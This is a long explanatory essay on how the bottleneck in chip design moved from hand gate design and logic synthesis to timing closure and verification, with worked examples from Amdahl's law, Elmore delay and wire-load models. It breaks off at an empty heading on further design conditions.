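# How the bottleneck in chip design moved from logic synthesis to timing, verification, power and software, and whether AI research will follow the same pattern

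## How a chip is designed and what makes one stage the bottleneck

Chip design turns a description of what an integrated circuit should do into a layout that a factory can manufacture. It can take years of research and development, hundreds of millions of dollars and thousands of engineers, according to SIA, the US semiconductor industry's trade association. Engineers once did much of this work by hand, but since the late 1980s software has taken over large parts of it. Both the software and the industry that sells it are called electronic design automation, or EDA.

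People in the field often describe the history of electronic design automation (EDA) as a moving bottleneck. A new tool speeds up the stage that was holding projects back, and soon another stage holds them back instead. We can call this bottleneck migration. The same could happen in AI research, where AI systems now do part of the work researchers used to do, and the chip industry has more than thirty years of experience to compare it with.

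### From specification to silicon

A chip starts as a specification of what it must do, how fast, and within what limits of power and price. Product managers, system architects and the customer set these initial requirements together, according to *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (2022), a study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group. The architects then divide the chip into blocks, decide which functions belong in hardware and which in software, and pass the hardware part to logic designers.

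Logic designers describe the chip at the register-transfer level (RTL), in a language such as Verilog or VHDL. A register holds a number until the next tick of the chip's clock, and RTL specifies the registers and the logic that moves data between them. A typical line describes logic that adds the numbers in registers A and B at each tick and puts the sum in register C. The line doesn't specify which gates do the addition or where they sit on the chip.

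A program then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. This step is called logic synthesis. If the adder works on 32-bit numbers, it alone needs a few hundred gates. In *Good Old Days*, a retrospective on EDA, Gajski (2003) put logic synthesis first among the field's successes because it changed the design flow from "do it" to "spec it".

The netlist goes to physical designers, who produce the layout. *ASIC Design Flow*, a guide from the ASEEC laboratory at the University of California, Davis, breaks their job into steps. They arrange the large blocks on the chip, position the gates inside each block, build the network that distributes the clock signal, and connect the gates with metal wires on several layers. Software does most of the positioning and wiring, which engineers call place and route.

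The wires have real lengths only at this point, and a long wire delays a signal. Physical designers run a timing check, which adds up the delays along every path from one register to the next and compares each total with the clock period. At one gigahertz, the period is a billionth of a second. If the sum of A and B reaches C later than that, the chip stores a wrong number. If a path is too slow, the designers enlarge gates, move them, or ask for a change in the RTL, and then check again. This loop, called timing closure, ends when every path fits within the clock period.

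Functional verification checks that a design does what the specification intends, since a design can meet its timing and still compute the wrong result. Much of the work of verification engineers, who are usually a separate team, is simulating the RTL on chosen inputs and reporting bugs to the designers. They can't test every input, even for the adder. Two 32-bit numbers form about 18 billion billion pairs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take more than 580 years.

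When the layout has passed its checks, the design team releases it for manufacture, a step called tape-out. The foundry, which makes the chip, sometimes finds problems that the team must correct before it produces a small first batch for testing, according to the electronics website All About Circuits. If the tests expose a serious fault, the team corrects the design and pays to have the chip manufactured again, which is called a respin. Each manufacturing run adds a fairly fixed wait of weeks or months. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001), or ITRS, the industry's joint forecast of its technical needs and costs, puts manufacturing cycles at weeks, with little uncertainty, and design and verification cycles at months or years, with a lot of uncertainty.

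Many chips also need their own software before anyone can sell them. This is especially true of a system-on-chip (SoC), which combines processors, memory and other blocks. ITRS described a division of labour in which one team builds a programmable platform, meaning the hardware and the software closest to it, and another team writes applications to run on the platform. Programmers can start before the foundry makes the chip by using an emulator, special hardware that imitates the unfinished chip several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary simulation does.

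### What "bottleneck" can mean

An engineer who calls verification "the bottleneck" may mean the effort it takes, the delays it causes or the faults it misses. Much of the disagreement over what automation did to chip design comes from confusing these meanings.

"Bottleneck" often means the stage that takes the largest share of effort or cost. ITRS used the word that way in 2001, when it called verification the dominant cost in the design process and reported that verification engineers outnumbered designers by two or three to one on the most complex projects. The same document put software at 80% of the cost of developing embedded systems, the computers inside products such as phones and cars. These statements can both be true because the first is about designing the chip and the second is about the whole system around it, so which stage has the largest share depends on how much of the system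 is counted.

A manager with a launch date cares more about the gating stage, which currently determines when the whole project can finish, than about the stage that takes the most work. Planners usually find the gating stage with the critical-path method, whose mathematics James Kelley set out in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* in 1961. They record how long each task takes and which tasks must come before it. The longest chain of dependent tasks sets the finish date, and a delay elsewhere doesn't change that date unless it exceeds the available slack. Suppose forty programmers write a chip's software in ten months while five engineers spend eleven months on its layout, and the product needs both. Software takes 400 person-months and layout takes 55, but layout is the gating stage because it finishes a month later. A tool that halved the programmers' time would save a great deal of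 money but wouldn't bring the launch forward.

"Bottleneck" can also refer to the kind of mistake that most often makes a chip fail and forces a respin. Such mistakes need not come from the stage that takes the most effort. A team that spends too little money and time on verification, for example, may lose months to a bug that more verification would have caught.

The different meanings of "bottleneck" are easy to confuse when reading recent survey figures. In Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which covers 604 participants, verification takes about half of project time and most projects are behind schedule. These results don't establish that verification causes the delays, because a stage can take half the project time as planned while something else runs late. The study also includes a warning against treating its results as separate causal claims.

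Harry Foster, Siemens's chief scientist for verification, reported in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of respondents on chip projects had first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version went to production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Logic and functional errors remained a major cause of respins, in which a chip is revised and manufactured again, but the other causes respondents reported included firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip), power, clocking and timing. Some of these failures belong to no single stage. According to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), even if every block is correct and the software boots on an emulator, the product can still fail when hardware, firmware and power behaviour interact under real working conditions. Siemens sells verification tools and so benefits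 if verification is seen as important, though Foster cautioned that the data do not support a single explanation.

### Amdahl's law

Arithmetic from computer architecture partly explains why bottlenecks move. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against machines with many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed went on housekeeping, the work of managing data, which had to be done one step at a time. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would then limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one, however many processors it had.

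Amdahl gave no equation. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, state the modern version, which applies to speeding up any part of a computation and works equally well for the stages of a project:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, s is the factor by which that part gets faster, and S is the speedup of the whole. As s grows without limit, S approaches 1/(1 − p), so the overall speedup is limited by 1 − p, the share of the original time spent on everything else.

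A chip project might take 100 units of time, with 40 for logic design, 20 for layout, 30 for verification and 10 for everything else. If a new tool makes logic design ten times faster, the fraction of the project it speeds up (p) is 0.4 and the speedup of that stage (s) is 10. The speedup of the whole project is then S = 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56.

| Stage | Time before | Time after | Share before | Share after |
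|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic design | 40 | 4 | 40% | 6% |
| Layout | 20 | 20 | 20% | 31% |
| Verification | 30 | 30 | 30% | 47% |
| Other | 10 | 10 | 10% | 16% |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 100% | 100% |

A tenfold improvement in logic design, the largest stage, has made the whole project about one and a half times as fast. Verification still takes 30 units, but its share of the project has risen from 30% to 47%. Even a tool that did logic design instantly would only cut the total from 100 units to 60, a speedup of 1.67.

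However, improving verification now speeds up the whole project more than it would have before the improvement in logic design. A tool that doubled the speed of verification would save 15 units in either case. Before the improvement, that would have cut the project from 100 units to 85, a speedup of 1.18. Now it would cut the project from 64 units to 49, a speedup of 1.31. Tool makers and managers therefore have good reason to turn to verification, even if it is no harder than before.

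A stage's rising share of project time is therefore weak evidence of a problem in that stage. If verification's share climbs from 30% to 47%, faster logic design may explain the whole increase. But if the hours spent on verification also rise, Amdahl's law can't explain the extra hours. The law implies nothing about failed chips, because it only covers time.

Even as a law about time, Amdahl's law holds only under conditions that chip projects tend to break. One is that the total amount of work stays fixed. Gustafson (1988) objected in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that this almost never happens in practice, because people use more powerful computers to solve bigger problems. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physical simulations on 1,024 processors. The serial part was 0.4% to 0.8% of the work, for which Amdahl's formula allows speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The group reached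 speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 by scaling up the problems to fit the machine.

Chips also grow. The number of transistors that fit on one has doubled roughly every two years, but designers' capacity to specify and verify correct designs has grown more slowly. Engineers call the difference the design productivity gap, and IEEE's reference page *Design Productivity* links it to decades of investment in tools and in the reuse of old designs. Growth helped in Gustafson's simulations because the extra work fell on the part that the processors sped up, so the slow part became a smaller share of the total. When the extra work falls on the slow part, Amdahl's law is too optimistic.

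The stages of a real project also overlap, whereas Amdahl's formula adds their times as if each began when the last one finished. Verification engineers write tests while designers are still writing RTL, and programmers develop software on emulators long before tape-out. When two stages run side by side, speeding up the shorter one doesn't change the finish date, even though the formula shows a speedup.

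Finally, speeding up one stage must not change the work in the others. Ford and Sterman (1997), in *Dynamic Modeling of Product Development Processes*, simulated product development with a model calibrated to a semiconductor project. Of the 16 possible dependencies within and between the phases of their project network, 13 were present. Defects pass downstream and spoil the work built on them until somebody notices and sends them back. Ford and Sterman argued that critical-path methods tend to ignore such loops or absorb them into the estimated length of each task. Smith and Eppinger's *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration* (1997) attributes the loops to engineering problems' dependence on one another's solutions, so better discipline alone is unlikely to remove them.

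In chip design, faster logic synthesis could make layout harder or easier. A tool that produces netlists quickly might produce ones that are difficult to lay out, and layout would then take longer than before. Or the speed might let designers go back and generate a better netlist, which would make layout easier.

The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors argued that long attention to other parts of the design process had produced enormous progress in logic synthesis, place and route, and generating tests for manufactured chips, "leaving verification as the bottleneck". It also gave a second cause. Chips were growing exponentially, and in the worst case the number of states to verify could grow exponentially with chip size, so verification would have become harder even if no design stage had been automated. The two causes are easy to confuse because both give verification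 a larger share of the project, but only the progress in tools bears on whether automating one stage of chip design repeatedly made another the bottleneck.

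## Logic synthesis replaces gate-level design by hand

In the early 1980s, engineers still chose a chip's logic gates and drew the connections between them by hand. Within about ten years, logic synthesis software was doing most of this work. Whether this moved the bottleneck depends on how much of a project's time the manual work had taken and what engineers still had to do afterward.

### Drawing gates by hand

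Intel's engineers designed their early processors with pencil and paper, often transistor by transistor, as Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues recount in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*. For the 80286, a 134,000-transistor processor released in 1982, they translated an RTL model by hand into schematics, which are drawings of gates and transistors. They then simulated the schematics and compared each signal with the RTL model at every clock tick. Whenever the design changed, they had to update both the model and the schematics.

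By then, companies such as Daisy and Mentor were selling workstations on which engineers could draw and simulate a circuit, according to Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002). The engineers still had to pick every gate themselves. Daisy's customers used the workstations to design gate arrays, chips with ready-made rows of transistors that only needed wiring, as former Daisy executive Harvey Jones recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Harvey Jones* (2009).

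*Synthesis in the CAD System Used to Design the VAX 9000 System* (Hooper and Eck, 1990) describes how Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, had divided logic design among three groups. Logic designers worked out the design on paper, simulation engineers turned it into a model, and technology engineers developed the gates that the designers could use. The designers then drew the schematics while the simulation engineers tried to keep their model matching them. Digital judged this method too slow and error-prone for the VAX 9000, a mainframe with about 700,000 gates, and wrote a synthesis program called SID.

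Hooper and Eck also roughly estimated how much of logic design was translation into gates. The gate files SID produced were on average 4.3 times as large as the RTL files it started from. From this they inferred that the designers had done 23% of the logic design and SID 77%. The estimate leaves out placement, routing, simulation and timing checks, so it doesn't measure SID's share of the whole project. File size is also a crude measure of effort, because a page of repetitive gates may take less thought than a few lines of RTL.

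### From an equation to gates

A synthesis program first parses the RTL to work out what each line requires, and separates the registers from the logic between them. Intel's program sent each block of logic through the later steps separately and put the registers back at the end. A block's outputs depend only on its current inputs, so each output can be described by a Boolean function, which gives 0 or 1 for every combination of input 0s and 1s.

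Suppose a chip has to decide when a processor may use a shared memory. The designer treats a busy memory and a free one as separate cases, and writes RTL that amounts to this:

G = R·U·B + R·U·B′ + R·T

The dot means "and", the plus sign means "or" and the prime means "not". The processor gets access (G) if it makes a request (R) that is urgent (U) while the memory is busy (B), if it makes an urgent request while the memory is free, or if it makes any request after a timer has run out (T). Building the function as written takes three AND gates, an OR gate and an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

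The program then simplifies the function. The first two terms differ only in B, so an urgent request succeeds whether or not the memory is busy, and B drops out:

G = R·U + R·T

This version needs two AND gates and one OR gate. An engineer can easily do the same on paper for a few inputs, but the number of input combinations doubles with each extra input, and thirty inputs have more than a billion. Programs therefore often settle for a good formula without proving it is the best. They can also use "don't care" conditions, which are input combinations whose result doesn't matter (Jiang and Devadas, 2008, *Logic Synthesis in a Nutshell*).

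Next comes restructuring. In the formula above, signals pass through two levels of gates, first the ANDs and then the OR. Multi-level logic allows more levels, so the program can pull out a part that several terms share and compute it once. Here both terms contain R:

G = R·(U + T)

Only one OR gate and one AND gate remain. In a larger circuit, several outputs can share a partial result in the same way, which saves gates but may make a signal pass through more of them.

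So far the gates are abstract. In the mapping step, the program implements the formula with cells from a library, a catalogue of ready-made gates with known sizes and delays. In CMOS, the usual chip technology, the simplest cells invert their results. A library may have a single cell that computes the opposite of R·(U + T). That cell and an inverter after it produce G with eight transistors, while three two-input NAND gates, which are AND gates with inverted outputs, would need twelve.

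Finally, the program adjusts the circuit for speed and area. U and T are interchangeable in the formula, so if T arrives late, the program can connect it to whichever of the cell's two inputs is faster. If G feeds many other gates, the program can substitute a larger inverter, which drives them faster but takes up more area. SID calculated a "timing debt" for each connection, the number of picoseconds by which a path exceeded its limit, and recalculated it as the circuit changed. On the VAX 9000's 77 gate-array chips, SID applied its rules about 384,000 times, 85,000 of them to improve timing by adjusting loads and logic.

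### From IBM to Synopsys

In 1980, Darringer and Joyner of IBM wrote in *A New Look at Logic Synthesis* that the literature recorded no commercial success in generating hardware automatically, despite many attempts. Darringer's *Automated logic synthesis* says that earlier programs had usually produced circuits that cost much more than an engineer's, and that the programs' running time could grow exponentially.

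IBM's researchers gave up looking for the smallest circuit. Changing a faulty chip had become so expensive that correctness mattered more and saving gates mattered less, as Joyner, Berman and colleagues (1981) argued in *Logic Synthesis Through Local Transformations*. The researchers instead used local transformations, which replace a small group of gates with an equivalent group, for example by removing two inverters in a row. Each replacement involves only a few gates, so the running time grows almost in proportion to circuit size. The results didn't have to be optimal, because the engineers' own circuits weren't optimal either, as Darringer, Davidson and colleagues (2000) explain in *EDA in IBM*.

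IBM put its Logic Synthesis System into production in 1982. Its developers soon found that they had to build in a timing calculator, and that local changes missed some redundant logic that only a search of the whole circuit could find. IBM also had to check that the synthesized gates matched the RTL, and used a second program to compare the two mathematically.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote programs to do the minimisation. Espresso simplified two-level logic, and MIS, published in 1987, restructured multi-level logic. Berkeley gave its software away, and Jiang and Devadas report that these programs became the core of commercial tools.

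Intel was an early user of Berkeley's programs, adopting them for the control logic of the 386, released in 1985. Control logic directs the rest of the processor. For the 486, released in 1989, Intel built a system that took control logic from RTL to layout. Engineers still designed the datapath, which carries and processes the data, by hand to make it dense and fast.

Intel's switch to CMOS with the 386 helped a great deal because CMOS suited standard cells. Intel's older circuits depended on individually sized transistors and tricks that a standard library couldn't represent. Gelsinger and colleagues think that CMOS, a hardware description language and synthesis raised productivity only when used together. Getting Intel's project groups to accept a common library was still hard, since each wanted some cells of its own.

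Synopsys, the company that brought synthesis to the wider market, grew out of General Electric. Aart de Geus's group there had devised a chip built partly from multiplexers, switches that pass on one of two signals, but engineers trained on ordinary gates found it hard to design with. The group wrote a program, SOCRATES, to do the design for them, de Geus recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Aart de Geus* (2009). It turned a function into a netlist in about 20 minutes. He said people were very good at designing with three or four gates, found 30 really hard and couldn't manage 300. When General Electric decided to leave the semiconductor business, the group started Synopsys.

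The new company's first product converted a finished netlist from one cell library to another, for engineers who still worked with gates. Its next, Design Compiler, made it practical to start from a hardware description language. Chakraborty and Olson (2012) of Synopsys date Design Compiler to 1988 in *Synthesis for Advanced Nodes*, but Electronic Design puts its first versions in 1986. In October 1988 the trade magazine VLSI Systems Design (1988) still questioned in a headline whether synthesis worked for systems with many chips and gates. The chip designer Decaluwe (2010) recalls in *The latest EDA innovation* that synthesis was well established by 1990.

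### How much work synthesis saved

The most detailed figures come from Digital. SID generated about 93% of the VAX 9000's gates. One of its rules built a 32-bit adder in about a minute of computer time, a job Hooper and Eck estimated at four person-days. Another rule, which set a parameter, took a tenth of a second and replaced only 15 to 30 seconds of work. Quality didn't suffer, at least for adders. SID's 64-bit adder took 3.2 nanoseconds, while the designers' best took 3.3 nanoseconds for 59 bits.

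If 23% of the logic design stayed with the designers, then by Amdahl's law even a program that ran instantly would have made logic design only 4.3 times as fast. Hooper and Eck don't report how long the logic design took, so we can't tell from their figures how close SID came to that limit.

The reported error rates were about one bug per 200 gates designed by hand and one per 20,000 gates designed by SID. That difference doesn't mean there was a hundredfold improvement in the same task.

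SID only had to translate the RTL correctly, while the designers also had to decide what the machine should do, and synthesis couldn't correct a wrong decision. The count of "hand-designed" gates also depends on the 23% estimate, although the designers had specified only 7% of the gates directly. Synthesis caused 13 bugs and the designers caused the other 540 or so, which Digital still needed simulation and a prototype to find.

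Logic design may not have been what held up the VAX 9000. According to Wikipedia's article *VAX 9000*, a weaker source than Digital's own engineers, the synthesised part was finished two years early, while problems elsewhere delayed the machine.

Intel's gains are harder to measure. Its processors grew from 275,000 transistors in the 386 to 1.2 million in the 486, and Gelsinger and colleagues believe that without new tools the 486 would have needed a much larger team than the 100 or so people who designed it. Synthesis accounts for only part of the gain, because the 486 also had 8 kilobytes of cache memory, a very repetitive design that takes up nearly 400,000 transistors at the usual six per bit.

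The Pentium, released in 1993, is a clearer case of a bottleneck moving. Synthesizing the control logic was no longer a problem, and Gelsinger and colleagues place the "productivity bottleneck" mainly in the datapath, where engineers still turned RTL into schematics by hand. But the datapath had also become much more complex, so automating the control logic was probably not the only reason the bottleneck moved.

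The evidence for Synopsys's program comes from the company itself. De Geus told the Computer History Museum that in late 1987 or early 1988, Sun Microsystems gave Synopsys a circuit that Sun's engineers had already designed. Within minutes, he said, the program produced a version 30% smaller and 30% faster, and Sun confirmed the result two or three weeks later. This was a single demonstration, and it tested how well the program could improve a finished circuit, which is easier than designing one from RTL. Chakraborty and Olson credit Design Compiler with cutting work "from days to hours and minutes", but give no measurements.

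The industry's roadmap, the ITRS, doesn't show how large the gain was either. It dates the RTL method to 1990 and uses that year as the baseline for its productivity figures, so the figures leave out the gain from synthesis itself.

### Settling timing before layout

In the 1980s, synthesis could meet timing targets before layout had set the wire lengths, because gates caused most of the delay. Ted Vucurevich of the EDA company Cadence made this point to Electronic Design about early logic simulation, which relied on the same fact. The library listed each gate's delay, so a program could add up most of the delay along a path without a layout. De Geus thought Synopsys differed from its rivals by building this calculation into synthesis, while they mostly minimised logic.

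Synthesis programs estimated a wire's load from the number of gates it connects, using a table called a wire-load model. Suppose a signal takes 10 nanoseconds to travel a path, and the wires account for one of them. If the estimate for the wires is off by 50%, the total is off by half a nanosecond, or 5%, which a small safety margin covers. If the wires accounted for five of the 10 nanoseconds, the same error would put the total off by 25%.

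Engineers knew that the guesses would sometimes fail. IBM's patent *Logic Synthesizer* expected some timing problems to appear only after placement and wiring. The designer would then change the specification or the constraints and run synthesis again. Digital planned to run SID twice on every chip, first with estimated wire delays and then, after other programs had placed and wired the gates, with delays calculated from the actual wires. The second run changed only what it had to, to avoid an endless loop between synthesis and layout. A small set of rules for rearranging connections and strengthening their signals made paths about 10% faster on all the chips. Wire delay therefore already mattered in 1990, and its share of the total delay grew as transistors shrank.

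## Wire delay and timing closure

Alpert, Chu and Villarrubia write in *The Coming of Age of Physical Synthesis* that while gates still caused most of the delay, a circuit's timing after placement mostly matched its timing before placement. During the 1990s, wires began to cause a large part of the delay, and the two no longer matched. Timing closure then became a loop between synthesis and layout that sometimes didn't end.

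### Why long wires don't get faster

To send a 1, a gate has to charge a wire and the gate inputs at its far end. The time this takes depends on the wire's resistance, which limits the current, and on its capacitance, which is the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt. Both are proportional to the wire's length.

Suppose a new manufacturing process halves every dimension on the chip. Each wire is half as wide and half as tall, so it has four times the resistance per micrometre. Its capacitance per micrometre stays about the same, because its surfaces are smaller but closer to the neighbouring wires. The transistors have about half as much capacitance to charge and switch about twice as fast.

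Engineers often estimate the combined effect with a formula called the Elmore delay. It multiplies each resistance by all the capacitance that charges through it, and adds up the products. For a gate with output resistance r, driving a wire with resistance R and capacitance C into an input with capacitance L, the delay is:

T = r(C + L) + R(C/2 + L)

The second term includes half of C because the wire's capacitance is spread along its length, so on average its charge passes through half of the wire's resistance. The formula is approximate, and Coudert (2001) warned in *The Quest for Design Closure* that it loses accuracy as wire resistance grows, but it is still accurate enough to show the trend.

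*Addressing the Timing Closure Problem by Integrating Logic Optimization and Placement* (Gosti, Khatri and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli) gives values for a 0.1-micrometre process. They work out to a resistance of about 0.65 ohms and a capacitance of about 0.074 femtofarads per micrometre of wire on the lowest layers, and 14 femtofarads for a gate. The table below compares this process with an imaginary older one whose dimensions are all twice as large, using an assumed gate output resistance of 1,000 ohms for both.

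| Connection | Older process | Newer process |
|---|---|---|
| Gate to an adjacent gate | 28 ps | 14 ps |
| Gate to a gate 2 mm away | 210 ps | 277 ps |
| The same connection if the wire shrinks to 1 mm | – | 122 ps |

The short connection is twice as fast in the newer process, while the 2-millimetre connection is about a third slower because the delay term that includes the wire's resistance rises from 33 to 115 picoseconds. Wires that shrink with the surrounding circuit do get faster, but by less than the gates.

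Designers can put important wires on the upper layers, where the metal is thicker. In the same 0.1-micrometre process, wires on the third and fourth layers have about a fifteenth of the resistance per micrometre, but they are much wider, so fewer fit. *Design Automation for Deepsubmicron* (Otten, Camposano and Groeneveld, 2002) reported that wires caused more delay than gates in many designs below 0.25 micrometres.

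### The loop between synthesis and layout

Before layout, a synthesis program estimated wire delay using a wire-load model, a table that listed a capacitance and a resistance for each number of inputs a wire might feed. *On the Relevance of Wire Load Models*, by Boese, Kahng and Mantik, gives an example in which a wire to one input has a capacitance of 7.25 femtofarads. The values were often averages from similar earlier designs. Designers who expected the placement program to keep the important wires short could multiply the whole table by a factor such as 0.5 or 0.75.

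Suppose a block has a clock period of 1,500 picoseconds, and one of its paths runs through eight gates. The registers at the two ends take up 200 picoseconds. Each gate takes 60 picoseconds plus 2 for every femtofarad it drives. The wire-load model estimates each wire's capacitance at 30 femtofarads, and the input at the end of the wire adds 20. Each gate then takes 160 picoseconds and the whole path takes 1,480, so it meets timing with 20 picoseconds to spare.

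After layout, seven of the wires are shorter than expected, with 20 femtofarads of capacitance each. The eighth runs to the far side of the block and has 250. The gates driving the short wires now take 140 picoseconds each, and the gate driving the long one takes 600. The path takes 1,780 picoseconds and misses the clock by 280, before counting the long wire's resistance.

Neither the synthesis program nor the layout program could easily repair this. Pedram's *Logical-Physical Co-design for Deep Submicron Circuits* explains that synthesis could change a circuit's timing drastically but had only a crude model of the wires. Layout modeled the wires accurately but did not change the gates.

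So the design went back to synthesis, this time with loads measured from the layout. The new netlist had different gates, so the placement program arranged them differently, and a different wire could turn out long. Telling the placement program to favour the slow paths helped only up to a point. Otten and colleagues describe how shortening some wires lengthened others, until an unexpected one set the chip's speed. According to Gosti and colleagues, the number of rounds was growing as processes shrank, and some designs might never converge.

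### Averages and worst paths

Seven of the eight wires in the example were shorter than the table predicted, but the path was still too slow. Errors tend to cancel out in a total, such as the combined length of all the wires. But a chip can run only as fast as its slowest path, and a single wire much longer than predicted can make a path the slowest. Scheffer and Nequist used this argument in 2000 against any statistical estimate of wire lengths.

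The chance that every path meets timing is low even when the delay estimates are usually right. Suppose a block has 1,000 paths that only just meet the clock period, and each has a 1% chance of being too slow after layout. If the errors are independent, ten paths fail on average, and the chance that none fails is about 0.004%.

Real wires also vary widely in capacitance. Boese and colleagues ran 15 industrial designs through a Cadence tool that combined synthesis with layout. Depending on the design, 72% to 90% of the wires feeding a single input had below-average capacitance, because a few very long wires raised the average. A table of averages therefore overestimates the capacitance of most wires and underestimates it for the few that cause timing problems.

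Gosti and colleagues found many underestimates in a benchmark circuit, especially among wires with few connections. Whether estimates are typically too high or too low depends on how the table is set. But the table has only one value for all wires with the same number of connections, so no setting can suit wires that differ this much.

Still, Boese of Cadence and his co-authors thought that critics of wire-load models had claimed more than their evidence supported, since it was mostly anecdotal or came from single designs. A gate has to charge the inputs it drives as well as the wire, so a bad estimate of the wire's load matters less when the inputs make up most of the total. In their designs, wires made up from 7% to 81% of the average load on single-input connections. An inaccurate estimate can also lead to a good circuit if it ranks the alternatives correctly. They concluded that the models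 were probably still useful somewhere in the design flow.

### "Merge or die"

If synthesis needed information about the layout and layout needed the freedom to change gates, the obvious answer was to combine them in one program. Keutzer, Newton and Shenoy (1997) presented *The future of logic synthesis and physical design in deep-submicron process geometries* at a symposium on physical design. That year's Design Automation Conference held a panel on the subject, subtitled "Merge or die!", and Pedram collected the six panellists' positions in *Physical Design and Synthesis*.

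Richard Bushroe of SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, was the most alarmed. He expected the number of timing-critical wires on a chip to rise from tens of thousands to perhaps millions, and thought the semiconductor industry would "die economically" without merged tools. Michael Jackson of Motorola thought that separate synthesis and layout would eventually be worth nothing. Chi-Ping Hsu of Avant!, which sold layout tools, wanted to optimise gates during layout, including during routing. Raul Camposano of Synopsys predicted that rough layout planning would accompany synthesis. Giovanni De Micheli of Stanford expected standard-cell libraries to decline as programs generated whole modules together with their layout.

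Antun Domic of Cadence was more cautious about merging synthesis and placement. Unlike placement, synthesis changes a circuit's gates, and the two relied on very different algorithms and data. He thought small changes after placement, such as resizing gates, might fix most of the violations and postpone the need for a merger.

By 2001 Cadence, Synopsys and Magma were already selling tools that combined synthesis with layout, and by 2007 such tools brought in hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Alpert and colleagues. But the flow they describe starts from an existing netlist, places it, and then makes local changes, which is close to what Domic had proposed as a stopgap. They describe the full integration of routing, which Hsu had wanted, as still to come.

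Synthesis as a separate step also kept some of its value. Two decades after the panel, *Logic Optimization and Synthesis*, by Amarú, Vuillod and colleagues, still described it as a key design step, though one that needed physical information early. De Micheli's forecast was the least accurate, since engineers were still placing standard cells in 2015, when Kahng's *New Game, New Goal Posts* reviewed the recent history of timing closure.

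Sylvester and Keutzer (1998), in *Getting to the bottom of deep submicron*, disputed the panel's premise. They argued that wires inside a block of modest size would stay manageable because the block and its wires shrink together with each process. The table above shows the same effect, with the delay falling from 210 to 122 picoseconds when the wire shrinks too. In *Rethinking deep-submicron circuit design*, Sylvester and Keutzer (1999) argued that existing methods should suffice for blocks of up to about 50,000 gates, and that beyond that size designers would have to concentrate on the long wires between blocks.

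Later evidence mostly supports them. Otten and colleagues came to a similar view in 2002, with a limit of about 100,000 gates. Measurements by Boese and colleagues also fit. In their six designs with more than 50,000 cells, the standard deviation of wire capacitance on single-input connections was 1.7 to 9.1 times the average load, compared with 0.3 to 2.3 times in the nine smaller designs. Size may not explain the whole gap, because the designs also differed in other ways, including clock periods that ranged from 3.3 to 100 nanoseconds.

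Keeping blocks small doesn't shorten the wires between them. As chips grew, they held more blocks, and by 2007 a signal might need several clock cycles to cross the chip.

### Resizing gates, repeating signals and moving cells

Otten and colleagues traced the timing closure problem to the fixed netlist. Synthesis set the size of each gate before the load it would drive was known, and the placement and routing programs had to work with that size. Gain-based synthesis instead sets each gate's delay first, then makes the gate large enough during layout to keep to that delay. This works because a gate's delay depends mainly on the ratio between the load it drives and its own input capacitance, so if the load and the gate's size both double, the delay stays the same.

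However, a larger gate is a heavier load for the gate before it. In the example path, a gate three times as strong would drive the long wire in 240 picoseconds instead of 600. Its input would also be three times as large, so the gate before it would take 80 picoseconds longer. The path would then take 1,500 picoseconds, exactly the clock period.

Because each gate's size affects the one before it, the program has to size them all together. For a gate that feeds one other gate, it can write the load c₁ as:

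c₁ = q + f·c₂

Here q is the capacitance of the wire between the two gates, c₂ is the load on the second gate, and f is the ratio of the second gate's input capacitance to c₂. The program fixed f when it chose the delay. A gate that feeds several others has one such term for each. Once placement supplies the wire capacitances, the program can solve the equations for the whole circuit to find every gate's size.

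Gain-based synthesis breaks down on long wires because a larger gate lowers only its own resistance, not the wire's. Kahng, in *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era*, classed it among methods that assume a result, in this case the delays, and then enforce it, which saves rounds of redesign but requires larger safety margins.

Designers reduce the delay of long wires by inserting repeaters, also called buffers, which are gates that pass a signal on unchanged but at full strength. A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so the delay they cause grows with the square of the length. In the newer process in the table, that delay is about 388 picoseconds for a 4-millimetre wire. Three repeaters would divide the wire into four equal pieces with delays of about 24 picoseconds each, or 97 in total, plus the delays of the repeaters.

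Otten and colleagues calculated that a signal crossing 10 millimetres of a 0.18-micrometre chip at full speed needs a repeater about every 2 millimetres, and that each repeater should be about 80 times the basic gate size. Ordinary cell libraries went up to only 16 times. Saxena, Menezes and colleagues at Intel studied how exponential growth in the number of repeaters would affect synthesis and layout. By 2007, a large chip could need hundreds of thousands of them. Repeaters use power and take up space. They also constrain the routing program, which has to bring the wire to each repeater even through a crowded part of the chip.

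Physical synthesis, the merged approach, uses both remedies after placement. In the flow Alpert and colleagues describe, the program places the netlist and calculates the timing from the gates' positions. It then resizes gates and inserts repeaters wherever a gate has too much to drive. The added and enlarged gates overlap their neighbours, so the program shifts gates until they all fit, ideally without moving any far.

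Next it works on the slowest paths, and can recalculate the timing after each change to see whether it helped. When it can't improve these any further, it makes simpler repairs to the other failing paths, which may number in the thousands, so that the designers have as little as possible left to fix. If the design is still far from meeting its timing, the designers have to make changes by hand or run the whole flow again, with the placement program now giving priority to the paths that failed.

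Gosti and colleagues went further and updated the placement while the program was still restructuring the logic, so the program never had to predict wire lengths from connection counts. This reduced delay on their test circuits, and when they optimised for delay, it also reduced area by 18% on average.

### More conditions to meet

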